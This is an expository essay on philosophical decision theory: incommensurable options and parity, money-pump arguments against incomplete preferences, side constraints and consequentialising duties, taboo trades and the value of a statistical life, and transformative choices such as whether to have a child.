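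Chang replies with a case in which the chooser has all the relevant knowledge, which Goodman (2021) retells in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. A diner who cares only about which dessert is tastier has tasted both lemon sorbet and apple pie, so can hardly be ignorant of how they taste. Neither is tastier, and adding whipped cream improves the pie but doesn't make it tastier than the sorbet. This is a good reply, although it assumes that people can reliably judge small differences in their own enjoyment.

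Another possibility is that "better" is vague. John Broome defends this view in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022). He assumes a standard account of vagueness, in which a vague word has many permissible precise meanings, called sharpenings. A statement is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening. One sharpening of "better career" might give more weight to income and another to artistic fulfilment, but both would rank every pair of careers.

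Raz's argument therefore fails, because its premises are never true together, even though neither career is definitely better. If a sharpening ranks one career above the other, the first premise is false. If it makes them exactly equal, the pay rise breaks the tie, so the third premise is false.

Broome once thought he could also show that vagueness leaves no room for any other kind of incommensurability. He relied on what he called the collapsing principle: if it is definitely false that y is better than x, but not definitely false that x is better than y, then x is definitely better than y. Suppose we compare staying in France with a range of ways of leaving, from a hopeless journey to a safe one, and some journeys in the middle are definitely neither better nor worse than staying. For slightly safer journeys, staying would definitely not be better, and it would be unclear whether leaving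 was. But the principle implies that leaving is definitely better in those cases, so they can't be unclear. Since "better" does have unclear cases, Broome concluded that no journeys were definitely neither better nor worse than staying.

Luke Elson found a counterexample to the collapsing principle. When he chooses a holiday destination, he cares only that the country is large. China is large, Ireland isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination for him than France, and it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The collapsing principle then implies that France is definitely better, and therefore definitely large. But the same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large. Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions, though he considers this one contrived and thinks the principle may hold in ordinary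 cases. Chang objects that the principle is plausible only for things we can measure in units, such as weight, where the slightest difference on a pair of scales settles which object is heavier. Without the principle, Broome can no longer prove that incommensurability is vagueness, though it may still be.

Chang also objects to the vagueness view in her chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book. If it is unclear whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can arbitrarily decide to call him bald, and nothing is left to settle. But if we arbitrarily decide to call investment banking a better career than interior design, we still don't know how the careers compare. She thinks high stakes don't explain this difference, because an arbitrary decision also leaves the question open when a teacher compares two children's finger paintings. Broome could answer that "better" is tied to what we ought to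 choose, which no decision about a word can change. But he would then need to explain why this kind of vagueness is so different from the ordinary kind.

### On a par

Chang accepts Raz's premises and conclusion but denies that the careers are incomparable. She thinks options can also be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. To show that we shouldn't rule this out by definition, she imagines someone who recognises only "better" and "worse". This person would have to call two identical bowls of ice cream incomparable, because neither tastes better. People who recognise only three relations may be making a similar mistake.

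Chang's main argument compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang claims that a small change in one respect cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. Working back up the series one sculptor at a time, she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo. Since none of the usual three relations (more, less or equally creative) holds between them, they must be on a par.

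Elson's *Heaps and Chains* (2014) raises the question of whether this argument is a sorites. In that ancient puzzle, removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, so a single grain must still be a heap. Many small steps, each plausible, can lead to a false conclusion. Chang's own position makes this worry more pressing, because it implies that somewhere in the series a tiny change turns "less creative than Mozart" into "on a par with Mozart". It isn't obvious why a tiny change could do that but could not produce incomparability.

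Chang's positive description of parity is also hard to pin down. She compares it to the distance between London and Glasgow, which has a size, 345 miles, but doesn't favour either city. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, objects that a single thing can be good, but distance exists only between two things, so neither city can have more of it than the other. He offers a definition that uses only "better than". Roughly, two things are on a par if neither is better and some third thing is better than one of them and only just fails to be better than the other. If this works, parity is less mysterious but also less of a discovery, since anyone who understands "better" already has the concepts needed to define it.

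On Wlodek Rabinowicz's more practical account of parity, one thing is better than another if we are rationally required to prefer it, and two things are on a par if we may prefer either. This fits the careers well, because wanting to be a clarinettist seems as reasonable as wanting to be a lawyer.

### The case for comparing everything

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, reject incommensurability on grounds of logic and language. We can tell that if John is "glofer" than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, then John is glofer than Fred, without knowing what "glof" means. Transitivity therefore seems to belong to the logic of comparatives in general. They argue that the same logic includes a principle they call Comparability: whenever a comparative such as "better" or "taller" applies to two things, either one has more of the quality or both have it equally. The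 principle does not cover whether the number five is bluer than a song, because "bluer" does not apply to them. They also allow for words with more than one meaning, so a seminar and Fifth Avenue need not be comparable in length, since "long" can describe time or distance.

If they are right, either the first or the third of Raz's premises is false, even if nobody can tell which. One set of their arguments uses Strong Monotonicity, the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't. The principle sounds undeniable, and it conflicts with Raz's example. Suppose the standard for a good career falls between the two legal careers, so that the better-paid one is good and the original is not. If the musical career is good, it is better than the original legal career, which contradicts the first premise. If it isn't good, the better-paid legal career is better than it, which contradicts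 the third.

*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlson, 2024) defends incomparability against these arguments. One possible defence accepts only a weaker principle, that anything at least as good as a good thing is itself good. It follows that a career that isn't good is not at least as good as one that is. To conclude that the good career is better, we must also assume that the two are comparable, which is the point in dispute. The linguistic argument still has some force, because people who deny Comparability must reject an inference that most speakers would make without hesitation.

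In a companion paper, Dorr and colleagues assume Comparability and use it to argue for further controversial claims about preference, belief and choice. They acknowledge that opponents may treat those claims as more reasons to reject Comparability.

### When values depend on one another

Someone who can rank every option may not be able to do so using fixed rates of exchange between the options' features. A tenant who values an hour of sun at £50 a month assumes it is worth that much whatever the rest of the flat is like. But the sun may be worth less if a long commute keeps the tenant out during the day.

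Chang gives the example of a life that becomes worse when it contains more pleasure, because the pleasure unbalances it. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz illustrate this with one life that scores 50 for both pleasure and meaning, and another that scores 100 for pleasure and 50 for meaning. If both weights are positive, no weighted sum of pleasure and meaning can rank the first life higher.

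Chang concludes that improving something in one respect, while leaving it as good in all others, can make it worse overall. Hedden and Muñoz think she has left out a respect. If balance matters, it should have its own score, for instance minus twice the gap between pleasure and meaning. The balanced life then scores 50, 50 and 0, for a total of 100, and the unbalanced life scores 100, 50 and −100, for a total of 50.

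They also describe a milder view, on which more of a value always improves a life, but by less the more of it the life already has. For example, if we add the square roots of the scores, a life with 49 each for pleasure and meaning gets 7 + 7 = 14, while a life with 100 for pleasure and 0 for meaning gets 10, even though the second life has the higher plain total (100 rather than 98).

Both methods produce a single number for each life. Interaction between values is therefore a good objection to crude scoring systems, but not to the idea of a single objective, which is in doubt only if some options cannot be ranked against each other.

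### A money pump for incomplete preferences

The main argument that rational people must have complete preferences is that without them they could lose something for nothing. Suppose a woman has an offer of the better-paid legal job (Law+). She prefers it to the original legal job (Law), but can't rank the orchestra job against either. Someone offers her the orchestra job in exchange for Law+. She doesn't prefer the job she would give up, so she accepts. Later she gets the chance to exchange the orchestra job for Law, and accepts for the same reason. She now has Law when she could have kept Law+.

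This could continue with slightly worse jobs each time. But the victim of the money pump for circular preferences wants to make every trade, whereas this woman merely doesn't object, so she could refuse any of the trades without going against her preferences.

*Money-Pump Arguments*, by Johan Gustafsson (2022), is the fullest recent defence of such arguments. Gustafsson requires the victim to know all the offers in advance, since losing to someone with more information is not a sign of irrationality. Critics reply that someone who knows the later offers can take them into account. If the woman expects to accept Law at the second stage, the first trade in effect exchanges Law+ for Law, and she should refuse it. If she expects to keep the orchestra job, the first trade is harmless.

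Gustafsson has a clever answer to this in the case of circular preferences. Take someone who has A, and who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She gets up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the sequence:

1. She can pay a small fee to keep A.
2. If she refuses, she can exchange A for B.
3. If she refuses again, she can exchange A for C.

At the third offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, so she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus the fee. If the fee is small enough, she still prefers A, so she pays. Looking ahead led her to pay for A, which she could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

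This reasoning needs a definite preference at every step, and the woman with the job offers doesn't have one. Gustafsson has to add a principle of precaution to force her to lose. Roughly, she should avoid any later choice in which she might permissibly end up worse off and could not end up better off. This principle is the least convincing part of the case for completeness, because if she fully controls the later choice, she can let it arise and then choose well.

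She could also protect herself by remembering what she has turned down. After giving up Law+, she could refuse anything worse than it, and so keep the orchestra job. Gustafsson objects that this violates decision-tree separability, the principle that only the options she can still reach affect what it is rational for her to do. On this principle, Law+ should no longer matter because she can no longer choose it.

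This point has some merit. Suppose Sartre's student refuses a safe passage to Britain that is clearly better than staying. The next day he can get only a riskier passage, which is still clearly better than staying. He should take it, although it is worse than the one he refused. A sensible rule about past options would therefore apply only when he can't rank what he has against what he is offered.

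Another way to make the past matter is to count "Law when I could have had Law+" as a different and worse outcome than Law. Like Broome in the Maurice case, Gustafsson allows this only if it is rational to care about the difference, and he argues that here it isn't.

The remaining reply is that the woman can make a plan and stick to it. Before the first offer, she could resolve to end up with either Law+ or the orchestra job. Gustafsson rejects this too, because separability implies that a past plan should not affect a present choice. His objection is strong against people with circular preferences, who would have to act against their current preferences to stick to a plan. It is much weaker here, because keeping the orchestra job goes against none of the woman's preferences. Her plan only has to settle a choice that her preferences leave open.

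Philosophers also disagree about whether the loss is a mistake. Chang thinks hard choices let people change direction in life, even if they lose something by it. Broome thinks the woman has definitely gone wrong in one of her two choices, though there may be no answer as to which. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry mentions the reply that a successful career takes commitment, so constant switching defeats the purpose. That is a good reason not to keep switching careers, but it doesn't apply to choices between desserts.

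### Optimising with several utility functions

Incomplete preferences can still be systematic. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004) that if a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the other axioms of expected utility theory, with a suitable version of continuity, a set of utility functions can represent them. The person considers one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If the functions disagree about which lottery is better, the person cannot rank the two.

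Suppose two functions represent the woman's preferences, one giving more weight to music and the other to income. We can also add a job teaching music.

| Job | Utility with more weight on music | Utility with more weight on income |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 4 | 7 |
| Law+ | 5 | 8 |
| Orchestra | 8 | 5 |
| Teaching | 6 | 6 |

Law+ scores higher than Law on both functions, so she prefers it. The functions rank every other pair differently. No job is at least as good as all the rest, so none is optimal in the usual sense. The economist Amartya Sen suggested that it is enough to choose a "maximal" option, one that no other option beats. This rules out Law but allows the other three jobs.

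A stricter rule, similar to one Broome has proposed for vague rankings, permits only options that are best on at least one of the functions, so it also rules out teaching. There is a good reason for this rule if she can gamble, because tossing a coin between Law+ and the orchestra gives an expected utility of 6.5 on both functions, which is more than teaching gives on either.

The table also explains the money pump. Exchanging Law+ for the orchestra job raises the music-weighted utility from 5 to 8 but lowers the income-weighted one from 8 to 5. Exchanging the orchestra job for Law then lowers the music-weighted utility from 8 to 4 and raises the income-weighted one from 5 to 7. Neither utility rises in both trades, so she could avoid the pump by picking one function at the start and using it throughout.

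Caspar Hare's puzzle about risk is a harder test. One ticket gives the woman Law plus a small bonus if a coin lands heads, and the orchestra job plus the same bonus if it lands tails. Another gives her the orchestra job on heads and Law on tails, with no bonus. However the coin lands, she doesn't prefer the first ticket's prize to the second's. Yet the first ticket gives her the same chance of each job plus a guaranteed bonus, and both utility functions give it a higher expected utility. Hare thinks she should take the first ticket, but philosophers still disagree.

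Some philosophers doubt that a choice can be justified just because no other option is better. Chang thinks a choice is justified only if some positive relation, such as parity, holds between the options. Raz thinks that if there are good reasons for each of two incommensurable options, those reasons justify choosing either. Raz's view seems enough for practical purposes, since a person who refused both careers because neither was best would be worse off than with either of them.

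If completeness fails, a single number can still help the woman avoid bad choices. Each column of the table is consistent with all her preferences, and so is any weighted average of the two, so choosing the highest score will never lead her to take Law when Law+ is available. But each column also ranks Law+ against the orchestra job, which she doesn't do. The two columns rank these jobs in opposite orders, and nothing in her preferences makes either order correct, so an adviser who maximised either column would be adding a judgement of their own.

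Options that cannot be ranked weaken the claim that a rational person must have one correct objective more than they weaken the claim that people choose as if they were maximising something. If a person with several utility functions always chooses music when those functions disagree, an observer may be unable to tell her from someone who has only the utility function that favours music. But her preferences can rule out many options and still leave several that she could reasonably choose, and this will happen more often the more her utility functions disagree.

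## Duties and things people refuse to trade

A person can resist a single objective even when they have no trouble ranking their options. Someone who has made a promise may know exactly what they would gain by breaking it and still think the gain is irrelevant. Many people think of rights and family loyalties in the same way. Either an objective can include such duties, or the duties limit what a person may do to pursue it.

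### One broken promise or two

Ana has promised to collect a friend from the station at noon. Her colleagues Ben and Carla have made similar promises to their own friends, but they plan to stay at home and watch football. Ana could drive over and persuade them both to go, but she would then miss her own friend's train. Suppose the three promises matter equally and nothing else is at stake. Two promises will be broken if Ana keeps hers, and one if she breaks it.

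The simplest way to put promises into an objective is to give each broken one a negative weight, say −10. If Ana keeps her promise, two others are broken and the score is −20. If she breaks it, the score is −10, so she should break it. Any negative weight gives the same result, because it applies equally to all three promises, but its size matters when promises are weighed against something else, such as money. If £100 is worth one point, Ana should break a promise for anything over £1,000.

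Giving promises absolute priority over money removes that price. Ana then chooses the option with the fewest broken promises and considers money only to break ties, so no sum can justify an extra broken promise. But she should still break her own promise, because one broken promise is fewer than two.

A constraint rules out options. If Ana may not break her promises, she can't break one to go to see her colleagues, however many other broken promises that would prevent. She could instead give extra weight to her own promises, for example by counting a broken promise as −30 if it is hers and −10 if it is anyone else's. She would then keep her promise if breaking it would stop two other people from breaking theirs, but would break it to stop four.

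| How Ana treats promises | Breaks hers for enough money? | Breaks hers to stop two others? | Breaks hers to stop four others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for all | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Absolute priority to having fewest broken | No | Yes | Yes |
| Triple weight for her own | Yes | No | Yes |
| Constraint | No | No | No |

In *Consequentializing Constraints*, Portmore (2021) interprets common-sense morality as forbidding someone to break a promise even to prevent two other people from each breaking a comparable one. This prohibition excludes the first two rows of the table. Loyalties are similar. In *Deontological ethics*, McNaughton and Rawling (2011) count special obligations as part of common-sense morality. A father's obligation to his children is not a duty to maximise the number of children who are well cared for, so he shouldn't neglect his own to get two other fathers to look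 after theirs.

### Nozick's side constraints

The American philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits "side constraints" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of a state that only protects people's rights. On his view, nobody may kill an innocent person, even if that is the only way to stop a murderer from killing three others. He contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", under which people should minimise the total number of violations and so should kill the innocent person.

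The two aims usually lead to the same conduct, because people who violate no rights also help keep the total number of violations low. They conflict when one violation would prevent several. Someone who wants to minimise violations counts everyone's violations equally. A side constraint concerns each person's own conduct, so Ben and Carla violate it by staying at home, but Ana doesn't violate it by failing to stop them.

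Nozick's argument starts from the separateness of persons. It makes sense to put up with a dentist's drill to avoid worse toothache, because the same person suffers and benefits. If one person suffers so that another can benefit, nobody has both the pain and the gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* points out that a utilitarian can reply that it is rational to reduce suffering wherever it occurs, and that a visit to the dentist is just the case where only one person is involved. Nozick also needs to show that imposing a loss on someone wrongs that person, which doesn't follow even if gains to others cannot outweigh the loss.

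Many philosophers find side constraints paradoxical because they forbid killing one person even when that would prevent three other killings. The Stanford entry argues that this puzzle assumes that killing is wrong because of its bad results, and that bad results add up across people. Nozick rejected both assumptions, so his position is not inconsistent, though this won't persuade anyone who finds the assumptions obvious.

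Nozick left open whether rights must give way to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Richard Arneson objects in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons might justify giving rights great force without making them absolute.

### When absolute priority defeats a single number

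Absolute priority can sometimes be expressed as a score. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) describes a cinemagoer who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. These preferences are lexicographic, like the rewards of the taxi that always puts safety before speed. With 40 rows of 50 seats, numbered from the front and from the left, the score 50 × row − column + 1 ranks all 2,000 seats correctly, because moving back a row adds 50 points and moving along a row adds at most 49.

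Ana can do something similar with broken promises because they come in whole numbers. If she has m pounds and there are n broken promises, she can use the score m/(m+1) − n. The fraction is always less than 1, so no amount of money makes up for one more broken promise. Dean proves in *Utility Maximization 2* that scores exist for any complete and transitive ranking of options that can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends.

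The problem arises when the good with priority varies continuously. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard example in 1954, using two continuous goods. In Ana's case, one is the chance that she keeps her promise, from 0 to 1, and the other is an infinitely divisible amount of money from £0 to £100. She always prefers the higher chance, and considers money only if the chances are exactly equal.

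Suppose we could give every option a number, with higher numbers for the options Ana prefers. She prefers a 50% chance with £100 to a 50% chance with £0, so there is a gap between their numbers. The gap for a 60% chance lies entirely above this one, because she prefers even a 60% chance with £0 to a 50% chance with £100. In the same way, every possible chance has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers, because there is a fraction between any two different numbers. We could therefore match every possible chance, which can be any number from 0 to 1, with a different fraction. Georg Cantor proved that this is impossible, because all the fractions can be put in an endless list but no list can include every number from 0 to 1. So no utility function can represent Ana's preferences.

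She can still choose the best option from any finite set, because her preferences are complete and transitive. Rizza (2015) shows in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings* that a score can even represent her preferences if we allow infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. If r is the amount of the good she puts first, s is the amount of the other good and ε is an infinitesimal, the score is r + εs. Debreu's example therefore only rules out measuring her objective with ordinary numbers.

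Preferences like these violate the continuity axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and few people would want to live by them. Two options almost never carry exactly the same chance, so money would almost never affect the choice. For example, Ana would pay £100 to reduce her chance of missing the train by one in a billion.

### Recasting duties as outcomes

Consequentialists hold that an act is right exactly when no available act has a better outcome. In 1993 the philosopher James Dreier described a simple way to turn almost any moral theory into a form of consequentialism, by counting whatever the theory treats as relevant about an act as part of its outcome. Philosophers call this "consequentialising". For example, if breaking promises is wrong under the theory, a broken promise counts as a bad outcome, and if the ban is absolute, avoiding that outcome takes priority over everything else.

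The ranking must be relative to Ana if it is to favour her going to the station. The outcome in which she breaks one promise has to be worse, from her position, than the outcome in which Ben and Carla break two. Ben needs a different ranking, which gives special weight to his own promise. Portmore defends an approach of this kind, in which each person aims not to break promises and gives this aim priority over minimising broken promises in general. Other aims can in principle outweigh it, as in the third row of the table.

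The ranking may also have to depend on time. As Portmore notes, a side constraint forbids an act even when it would reduce the number of such acts that the same person commits. Ana must not break a promise today to stop herself breaking two next week. If her objective were to minimise her own broken promises, she ought to break today's, so the ranking has to count breaking one promise now as worse than breaking two later.

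Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, asks whether every moral theory can be recast in this way. He requires a single complete ranking of outcomes that is the same for everyone, and the right acts must always be those whose outcomes rank highest. He proves that a theory has such a ranking if and only if it meets three conditions.

One is agent neutrality, which means that what is right doesn't depend on who is choosing between the outcomes. Suppose either Ana or Ben will break a promise, and one of them must choose which outcome happens. Under the constraint, whoever chooses should pick the outcome in which the other person breaks a promise, so Ana and Ben should choose differently, and no shared ranking can give both answers. Brown considers the reply that both are maximising the same thing, what is good relative to the chooser, just as two runners in a race both aim to win. He objects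 that many different rankings would then fit the theory equally well, because nobody's choice depends on how an outcome for Ana compares with an outcome for Ben. He concludes that, under such theories, each person maximises a different thing.

This is hardly a problem for the claim that Ana has a single objective of her own. It is more of a problem for a society, because people can all accept the same duty to keep promises and still rank outcomes differently. Not everyone agrees with Brown. Howard argues in *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View* that even a theory with agent-neutral values can include such constraints, and Dougherty (2011) argues in *Agent-neutral deontology* that some theories based on duties are agent-neutral.

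Brown's next condition is that there are no moral dilemmas, meaning that at least one available act is always right. Suppose Ana has promised to be at two different stations at noon. If breaking a promise is always wrong, everything she can do is wrong. But a complete ranking of a finite set of options always has at least one top option, so a maximiser always has a permissible choice.

The last condition is dominance: if one option is right and another wrong in some choice, the second can never be right when the first is available. Some forms of satisficing violate this condition. Brown imagines a theory that permits any option with at least 80% of the highest available total well-being. If the options score 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so the option scoring 80 is wrong. If an option scoring 60 replaces the one scoring 120, the cut-off falls to 80 and the option scoring 80 becomes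 right, even though the option scoring 100 is available and right in both cases. A single ranking would have to place the option scoring 80 both below the one scoring 100 and level with it. Satisficing with a fixed cut-off would avoid this problem.

Even a successful recasting may reproduce a theory's verdicts but lose its reasons. Ana presumably goes to the station because she promised her friend that she would. A critic can say that breaking the promise ranks low only because it would be wrong, so the ranking doesn't explain why it is wrong. Brown sets this objection aside by defining consequentialism as a claim about which acts are right, not why they are right. Portmore answers it by arguing that what Ana ought to aim at explains how she ought to act, whereas a believer in side constraints thinks she should aim never to break promises because she must never break them. Portmore bases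 those aims on a Kantian account of the value of persons. If that account is independently convincing, his theory does supply a reason. A ranking fitted to the verdicts one at a time does not, although it could still be used to predict what Ana will do.

### Taboo trades

Psychologists have studied how people react to proposed trades that most consider wrong. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) call a value sacred if a community treats it as infinitely important, which rules out comparing it with something like money. They recruited 127 students from campus political groups and identified 90 as consistent libertarians, conservatives, liberals or Marxist socialists. The students judged five routine purchases, such as food and house cleaning, and nine taboo ones, including votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan.

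Outrage averaged 2.68 for the routine purchases and 4.48 for the taboo ones on a scale from 1 to 7. The libertarians were barely annoyed by either, while the socialists objected even to the routine purchases more than the other groups did. Tetlock and colleagues also asked the students whether they would volunteer to fight a fictitious proposal to legalise selling adoption rights. Willingness averaged 5.68 for liberals and 5.46 for conservatives who answered after judging the taboo purchases, compared with 4.35 and 4.48 for those who answered beforehand. They suggest that merely thinking about such trades makes people feel tainted, but accept that the list may instead have made the threat seem more real.

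In another experiment, 228 people read about a hospital manager. In one version, he could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy, or on things such as equipment and salaries. In the other, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only available liver. Some participants read that he decided quickly, and others that he thought for a long time.

When Robert had to choose between saving Johnny and keeping the money, outrage averaged 5.41 if he kept the money and 2.45 if he saved the boy. Even when he saved Johnny, people were more outraged if he thought for a long time first (3.43) than if he decided quickly (1.51). When he had to choose between two boys, people were less outraged if he thought for a long time (3.18) than if he decided quickly (4.37).

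These participants had no difficulty ranking Johnny and the money, but they objected to Robert weighing one against the other, even when he reached the answer they wanted. Tetlock and colleagues argue that some relationships require people not to make certain comparisons, so anyone who puts a price on a friendship is already failing as a friend. A defender of maximising can accept this and, like Bentham, treat the objective as a standard rather than a method for making decisions. Brown adds that aiming directly at a goal can defeat it, as when people try to fall asleep.

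The experiments also do not show that anyone gives a life infinite weight. Preferring Johnny's life to $1,000,000 requires only that his life be worth more than that. Tetlock and colleagues warn that what people say about sacred values may differ from what they choose. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade when it is presented as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. The outrage at such trades is evidence of a strong social rule about how to talk and think, but describing a trade differently can get round that rule.

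### The price of a small risk

People also trade safety for money without outrage. They take dangerous jobs for higher pay and buy cars that lack some available safety features. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) lists job choices and consumer purchases among the private decisions in which preventing injury and death is a significant factor.

Economists use such choices to estimate the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average there would be one fewer death. The value is the payment divided by the reduction in risk:

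$142 ÷ 0.00001 = $14.2 million

A worker who demands an extra $1,420 a year to accept an additional 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death implicitly values a statistical life at $14.2 million. This is also the current official value in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At $14.2 million, a crash barrier that would prevent one death and had no other benefits would be worth building for $10 million but not for $20 million.

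The official figure also depends on a judgement about how to value different people's lives. In April 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's, but in February 2026 it returned to one value for all ages. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist Kip Viscusi, who saw "no sound rationale" for the doubling.

These trades are strong evidence that people don't give survival absolute priority, since anyone who did would refuse them all. They are weaker evidence that people endorse a particular price, because workers may not know the risks or may have no safer job available. They also don't show that anyone would agree to die for $14.2 million.

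Someone who wouldn't accept certain death for any amount of money doesn't necessarily give their life infinite value, because an ordinary utility function can produce the same refusal. Suppose a woman gives death a utility of 0 and her present life 0.9, and extra money can bring her life close to 1 but never reach it. She would accept a 1% risk of death if the money raised the utility of surviving to 0.91, because 0.99 × 0.91 is more than 0.9. But she would refuse a 10% risk at any price, because a 90% chance of something worth less than 1 is always worth less than 0.9. The participants who wanted Robert to save Johnny at once may not have disagreed with the officials, since $1 million is far below $14.2 million.

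This evidence counts less against side constraints than against absolute priority. A transport department can decline to build a $20 million barrier and still hold that nobody may kill a pedestrian to save $20 million. But someone who accepts side constraints also has to decide which risks people may impose on others, because a ban on every risk of killing would forbid driving. Portmore considers a constraint that allows killing an innocent person only to save at least 1,000 lives, and lowers that number in proportion to the risk of killing. In his example, Paola can spin a wheel that will certainly save 499 people but has a 50% chance of killing a bystander. She may not spin it, because a 50% risk requires saving at least 500 lives. This is still a constraint, but somebody has to choose the figure of 1,000, which is much like choosing a weight.

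## Aims that are worked out or changed along the way

A chess player wants the same thing throughout a game, but other choices can change what a person cares about. We ignored this when we assumed that the graduate with three job offers would still care about the same things after a few years in Aberdeen. People also take up music or religion hoping to acquire a value they don't yet have, and some people stop wanting things because they have no chance of getting them.

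### Whether to have a child

Prospective parents often try to imagine life with a child and life without one, then choose the life they would prefer. The American philosopher L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, argues that nobody can choose rationally in this way. Her argument has four premises:

1. Choosing rationally requires at least a rough value for each possible outcome.
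2. For people who choose in this way, the value of having a child depends mainly on what it would be like for them.
3. They can't know what it would be like until they have a child.
4. Without knowing what it would be like, they have no rational basis for even a rough value.

They therefore can't rationally choose to have a child on this basis, or to remain childless, because both choices require the same comparison.

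Paul uses Frank Jackson's story of Mary to show that experience can teach what books can't. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows all the physics of colour, but she learns what red looks like only when she leaves. Paul adds that Mary can't tell beforehand whether seeing red will delight or terrify her. Paul thinks having a first child is similar, and that it often also changes a person's deepest preferences. She calls an experience "transformative" if it both teaches something that only experience can teach and changes those preferences.

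Paul allows that people can choose rationally on other grounds, such as needing an heir or more hands on the farm. They could also rely on how satisfied other parents are. Most of the studies she cites found parents no happier than childless people, and some found them less happy, though one found that fathers were more satisfied with their lives. But a woman who had always wanted a child would have to ignore her own wishes to decide this way, which Paul finds bizarre.

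Many critics reject the claim that people can't know what parenthood would be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several of their arguments. Elizabeth Harman thinks someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling has some evidence of what it would be like. Sharadin points out that many people already know what it is like to be short of sleep and money. Zimmerman and Ullman compare the choice to trying an unfamiliar yellow grape, since people who have eaten green and red grapes can make a sensible guess about it. Paul replied to Harman that if the earlier experience was similar enough, the transformation had already happened. This reply protects her premise but limits her argument to people who have had no similar experience, and it is unclear how many prospective parents that leaves.

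In *Big Decisions* (2006), the Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had already raised a different difficulty, that big decisions change the beliefs and values a person would use to weigh costs and benefits. She compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for medium-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* (Oxford University Press, 2021) illustrates the medium and small cases with shopping. Planning the week's groceries suits a calculation of costs and benefits, but a shopper facing identical boxes of cornflakes has nothing to calculate and just picks one.

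Ullmann-Margalit mentions a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring and was happy. Paul's argument doesn't capture his difficulty, because the man predicted the change correctly. He didn't know whether to judge it by the values he had or by those he would acquire. Ullmann-Margalit thought that such a choice could not be rational but might still be reasonable, though she didn't settle what would make it reasonable.

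### Weighting past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2018) proposes a way to calculate the best choice even when a person's values change. Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, had spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He treats a person as a group of selves with different values, and scores each outcome by a weighted average of the utilities those selves give it.

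Suppose Maya wanted children at 20 but, at 35, prefers to remain childless. She expects that having a child would change her values again.

| Whose utilities | Childless life | Parenthood |
|---|---|---|
| Maya at 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Maya now | 7 | 4 |
| Maya later, if she has a child | 3 | 9 |
| Maya later, if she doesn't | 7 | 4 |

In Pettigrew's method, only the selves who exist in an outcome help to score it. If Maya remains childless, she never becomes the devoted parent who would give that life a 3, so the 3 is not counted. Maya at 20 is left out for now, so if her present self has weight w, her later self has weight 1 − w. Parenthood then scores 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w, and childlessness scores 7. Parenthood scores higher if w is less than 0.4.

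| Weights (at 20, now, later) | Childless life | Parenthood |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 0, 0.3, 0.7 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 6 | 6.3 |

The answer therefore depends on the weights. In his short piece *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Pettigrew argues that Maya must give some weight to her future selves because her decision affects them. He adds that she may also owe something to her past selves if she benefits from their sacrifices. But he accepts that these duties don't determine the exact weights.

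Deciding only by the values one will have afterwards can fail, because each option may lead to values that favour the other. Pettigrew gives the example of a novelist called Cheragh. Writing her novel would raise her literary standards so much that she would think the book bad and regret writing it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, which the book would have met, and regret not writing it.

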